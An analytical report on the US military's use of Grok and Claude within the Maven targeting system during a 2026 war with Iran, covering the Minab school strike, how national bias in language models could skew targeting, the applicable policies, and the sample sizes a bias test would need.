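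Stanley wrote that the department relied on the Grok Gov Model, a group of "derivatives" of xAI's commercial products, and had deployed it in Maven for targeting, intelligence, readiness and recruitment. As an example, he wrote that "MSS frontier workflows" (MSS is the Maven Smart System) had enabled US forces to hit 2,000 separate targets with over 2,000 munitions in 96 hours during Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran that began on 28 February. At the end of the same sentence, which The Debrief quotes in full, he credited the Grok Gov Model with greatly increased efficiency.

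Stanley's statement attributes the strikes to Maven's workflows and the efficiency to Grok. The memorandum in the U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) shortened this to a claim that Grok, through Maven, had enabled the strikes. Sunil (2026), in *Pentagon officials say Grok was used to fire 2,000 missiles at Iran*, went further, writing that the administration had used the chatbot to launch missiles. Stanley did not claim that Grok launched anything, and Terrill (2026), in *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury*, notes that Stanley did not explain how operators used it in combat.

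Stanley also had a reason to make Grok sound indispensable, because he was arguing that a court should not cut off its power supply. Stanciuc (2026), in *Grok helped strike 2,000 targets at Iran*, objects that the government disclosed the use of a consumer AI product in a bombing campaign only to keep a data centre running. But Stanley was writing under oath, so his statement is good evidence that Maven included Grok by June, though much weaker evidence of how much Grok contributed during those 96 hours.

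### Claude, Grok and the Maven system

Maven combines information from many sources on a single map. One command's version had 179 sources in 2024. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, computer-vision models look for possible targets in drone and satellite images and mark them with yellow boxes. A user can then select a target, compare the available aircraft or weapons, order the strike and watch the result, all in the same program.

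Language models let users ask questions in ordinary English, analyse documents and get suggestions for what to do next. They can also look for patterns in thousands of detections made by the computer-vision models. An unnamed official quoted by CSIS estimated that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

Before Stanley's statement became public, CSIS reported that Claude had powered these language functions "to date". It was unclear which other companies' models, if any, would be added. CSIS also quotes Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, as saying the department had been "single-threaded" on one AI vendor and could not easily switch on other models in classified systems. If so, Grok was probably little used for these functions in the first days of the war.

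Yet Terrill places Stanley's 96 hours in the first four days, which fits CSIS's figure of more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Middle East Eye's *US used Musk’s Grok AI to deploy 2,000 munitions during Iran war* (2026) points out that Stanley gave no dates, so he may have meant a later period, when Grok could have been more fully integrated. Maven may also have run Grok and Claude at once for different tasks. Or Stanley may have credited Grok with the output of a system that relied mainly on Claude and computer vision.

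*Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, a news agency report carried by Space War, says that Claude initially powered Maven and that Grok was in use by June, but not when Grok was added. Stanley also wrote that Maven users process nearly 2 billion tokens a day on the top-secret network, but did not give Grok's share. Logs of which model handled each request would show when and how much Grok was used, but the Pentagon has not published any.

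Anthropic has described Claude's military uses as including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. xAI has been more direct about targeting. In October 2026 it told an appeals court that the military "relies on Grok for targeting operations in an ongoing military conflict", according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). The company did not name the conflict, and it made the claim while again trying to protect its turbines. Based on the two filings, Grok probably now has some role in targeting, but they don't show whether it suggests targets, summarises reports about them or does something more routine.

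### The school in Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the war, a strike destroyed a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Middle East Eye reports 156 deaths, including 120 children, while Sunil reports at least 175. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a New York Times report that an ongoing US investigation had found the United States responsible.

Common Dreams reports that in March more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth whether AI had identified the school as a target. Stanley's June statement didn't name any of the 2,000 targets, so it doesn't show whether the school was among them.

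Press reports citing US officials blame the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI (Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir, which built Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026).

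No public finding attributes the strike to values that a model learned from its training text. The reported causes could have produced the same error without such values, because an old record that lists a school as a military building would mislead a fair model too. The strike is therefore evidence about stale data and poor checking rather than learned prejudice. It does show how much damage can follow when people fail to catch an error, whatever its source.

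### Where skewed values could change a decision

Developers usually train computer-vision models on images chosen for one task, such as recognising vehicles. These models can make serious mistakes, but they are not trained on forum posts. Hostility learned from human conversation would therefore enter a system like Maven mainly through its language models. There is no public evidence that such hostility has affected a strike, but it could affect several kinds of work.

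An analyst who asks a model to summarise 40 reports about a village sees only what the model includes. The model might call the same men "residents" or "militants", or leave out the one report that they were gathering for a funeral. A toxicity filter would miss either choice, as Scatter Lab's keyword filter missed Luda's insults. The analyst could catch the slant by reading the original reports, but summaries are meant to save analysts that reading.

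**Ranking threats.** A small bias in scores can have a large effect at the top of a list. Suppose two nationalities have the same bell-shaped distribution of true threat scores, and analysts investigate everyone above a threshold that 5% of each group would exceed. If a model adds 0.3 standard deviations to one group's scores, 8.9% of that group will exceed the threshold, making its members almost 80% more likely to be investigated than members of the other group.

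Commanders usually choose among options that their staff present. If a model drafts three forceful options and no diplomatic one, even a careful commander will choose a forceful one. If a model associates North Korea with nuclear threats, as Jensen and colleagues' benchmark results may suggest, it could draft harsher options for an American user facing that country.

When a military chooses targets, the evidence is often ambiguous, and how a person or model interprets it depends partly on prior expectations. Suppose a video shows men loading long objects into a truck, which fighters are five times as likely to do as civilians. Someone who starts with a 5% chance that the men are fighters should raise it to 21%. A model that starts at 10% because of the men's nationality would reach 36%. If the model flags anything above 30%, it would flag the truck only because of that prejudice.

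Prior expectations are legitimate when they come from good information about the place and time. For example, the starting estimate should be higher in an area where fighters have been active for a week. An estimate based on how strangers on the internet write about a nationality is a problem because the user can't see its source and may count it as independent evidence.

### The case for using the models, and its limits

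Supporters argue that Maven gives people more time to think. Drew Cukor, who led the project at its start, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. CSIS cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a unit of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the Iraq war. In CSIS's view, the system can speed up decisions without sacrificing judgement, since people still review the labels that AI produces.

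This argument is strong if commanders use the saved time for checking, but they can also use it to strike more targets. Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett, whose analysis The Debrief quotes, warn that such systems put "new layers of abstraction" between decision-makers and the consequences of their decisions. They cite US Central Command's claim that it was generating 1,000 targets an hour. Checking each target for ten minutes would take 167 people working continuously. Even the 2,000 strikes in Stanley's example average one every three minutes.

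Human approval protects against skewed values only if the person approving has information that did not come through the model. If the same model produces a slanted summary, ranking and list of options, the three will agree, and the reader may mistake their agreement for confirmation.

If xAI's account of Grok's antisemitic posts is right, a government version with different instructions and no public threads to copy should behave better. But Stanley described the Grok Gov Model as a derivative of commercial products, so it probably shares their largely undisclosed pretraining text. SecureWorld (2026) leaves open whether the military versions differ meaningfully from the commercial ones or inherit the same risks "behind a government login page". The promised insights from X could also bring hostile posts back into Grok's context.

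Trolls can't talk to a model on a top-secret network as they did to Tay, and the military version of ChatGPT keeps users' data within its environment and does not use it for training. Neither measure removes what a model learned before deployment. Classified documents can also be slanted by informants' grudges or propaganda in intercepted messages, so a model given only secret material may still repeat those biases.

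Grok and ChatGPT reached Impact Level 5 for GenAI.mil. This security standard covers whether a cloud environment can safely store and process sensitive unclassified data, not how a model behaves, so a model that consistently described one nationality as dangerous could meet it.

Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety expert at the AI Now Institute, argues that independent assessment has always been a core requirement for military and safety-critical systems. She cited Grok's praise of Hitler as an example of the risks of abandoning it. The Pentagon's reply is mostly about speed and competition. The Justice Department's filing quotes a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 that blames earlier administrations' "undue bureaucracy" for slowing the adoption of AI and leaving the military dependent on single vendors. Having several vendors helps if staff compare their models' answers, but agreement between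 two models is weaker evidence of fairness than it seems, because American and Chinese models showed similar national biases in *PowerBench*.

### What the rules require

None of the three main US policies relevant to these systems requires testing whether a model treats national, ethnic or religious groups differently.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025, nine days after the Pentagon announced its contracts. It requires language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that should not distort their answers. Developers must not intentionally encode partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Skewed values are unintended by definition, so a developer could follow this rule and still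 sell a model hostile to a nationality. Such hostility might breach the requirement of truthfulness, but the order doesn't specify how to measure it. The order also allows exceptions for national security systems, which could include Maven.

Defense Department Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023, covers autonomy in weapons and requires realistic testing and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also refers to the department's ethical principles for AI, one of which commits the department to deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. This is the closest any of the three policies comes to addressing the problem, but the principle sets no test for bias and no acceptable level of it. The directive applies to weapons that select or engage targets, so software that suggests a target to a person, who then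 orders an ordinary aircraft to strike it, probably falls outside most of its requirements.

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 gave the Pentagon's AI office 90 days to set benchmarks for "model objectivity" as a main criterion for buying models. Those benchmarks could include a comparison between nationalities, but the strategy did not require one. It focused mainly on ideological tuning and on companies' restrictions on lawful military use. It also aimed to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time for testing. According to a summary from Fudan University, the strategy's projects include a network of AI agents for campaign planning, battle management and decision support.

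Congress has focused on who makes the decisions. A bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in 2026 would keep human commanders in charge of life-and-death decisions and ban AI from nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. This would address the worst outcomes, but it would do less to prevent a commander from relying on a biased summary when making the final decision.

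### How large a test would have to be

A simple test for national bias uses pairs of realistic reports that differ only in the nationality mentioned, in situations where nationality should make no difference. An evaluator asks the model whether the people in each report are hostile, then compares how often the model classifies people of each nationality as hostile.

Suppose the true rates are 10% for one nationality and 15% for the other. The number of independent answers needed for each is

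n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.10, p₂ is 0.15 and p̄ is their average, 0.125. The figure 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no real difference (5% significance). The figure 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size when it exists (80% power). The result is 686, or about 690 answers per nationality.

The table shows how quickly the number grows as the difference gets smaller. The last column shows the effect each difference would have if the model assessed 2,000 people or groups of the less favoured nationality.

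| Hostile assessments, first nationality | Hostile assessments, second nationality | Answers needed per nationality | Extra hostile assessments in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | about 200 | 200 |
| 10% | 15% | about 690 | 100 |
| 10% | 12% | about 3,840 | 40 |
| 10% | 11% | about 14,750 | 20 |

A test with 690 answers per nationality would have only about a 9% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 11%. Finding no bias in a small test therefore can't rule out a bias that would matter in a large campaign. Real biases may well be this small, as they were in *PowerBench*.

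These figures assume that every answer is independent, but answers to the same scenario tend to resemble one another. To allow for this, statisticians multiply the number of answers by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of answers per scenario and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With five answers per scenario and a ρ of 0.5, the multiplier is 3, so an evaluator would need about 2,070 answers from 414 scenarios for each nationality. Using the same scenarios for both nationalities and comparing the answers in pairs can win back some of this loss, because a report that sounds alarming will usually sound alarming in both versions.

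Testing more groups also raises the number of answers needed. Ten nationalities make 45 pairs, and at 5% significance about two would appear to differ by chance alone. Dividing the 5% by 45 prevents most of these false alarms, but detecting a rise from 10% to 15% then requires about 1,470 independent answers per nationality.

The cost of such a test doesn't justify skipping it, since Jensen and colleagues collected far more answers for their benchmark. Writing several hundred realistic scenarios is harder, and the best ones might have to be classified. The evaluator also needs to test the version that staff use, with its system prompt, search tools and stored documents. If the Pentagon does install new models within a month of their release, it would have to repeat the test each time.
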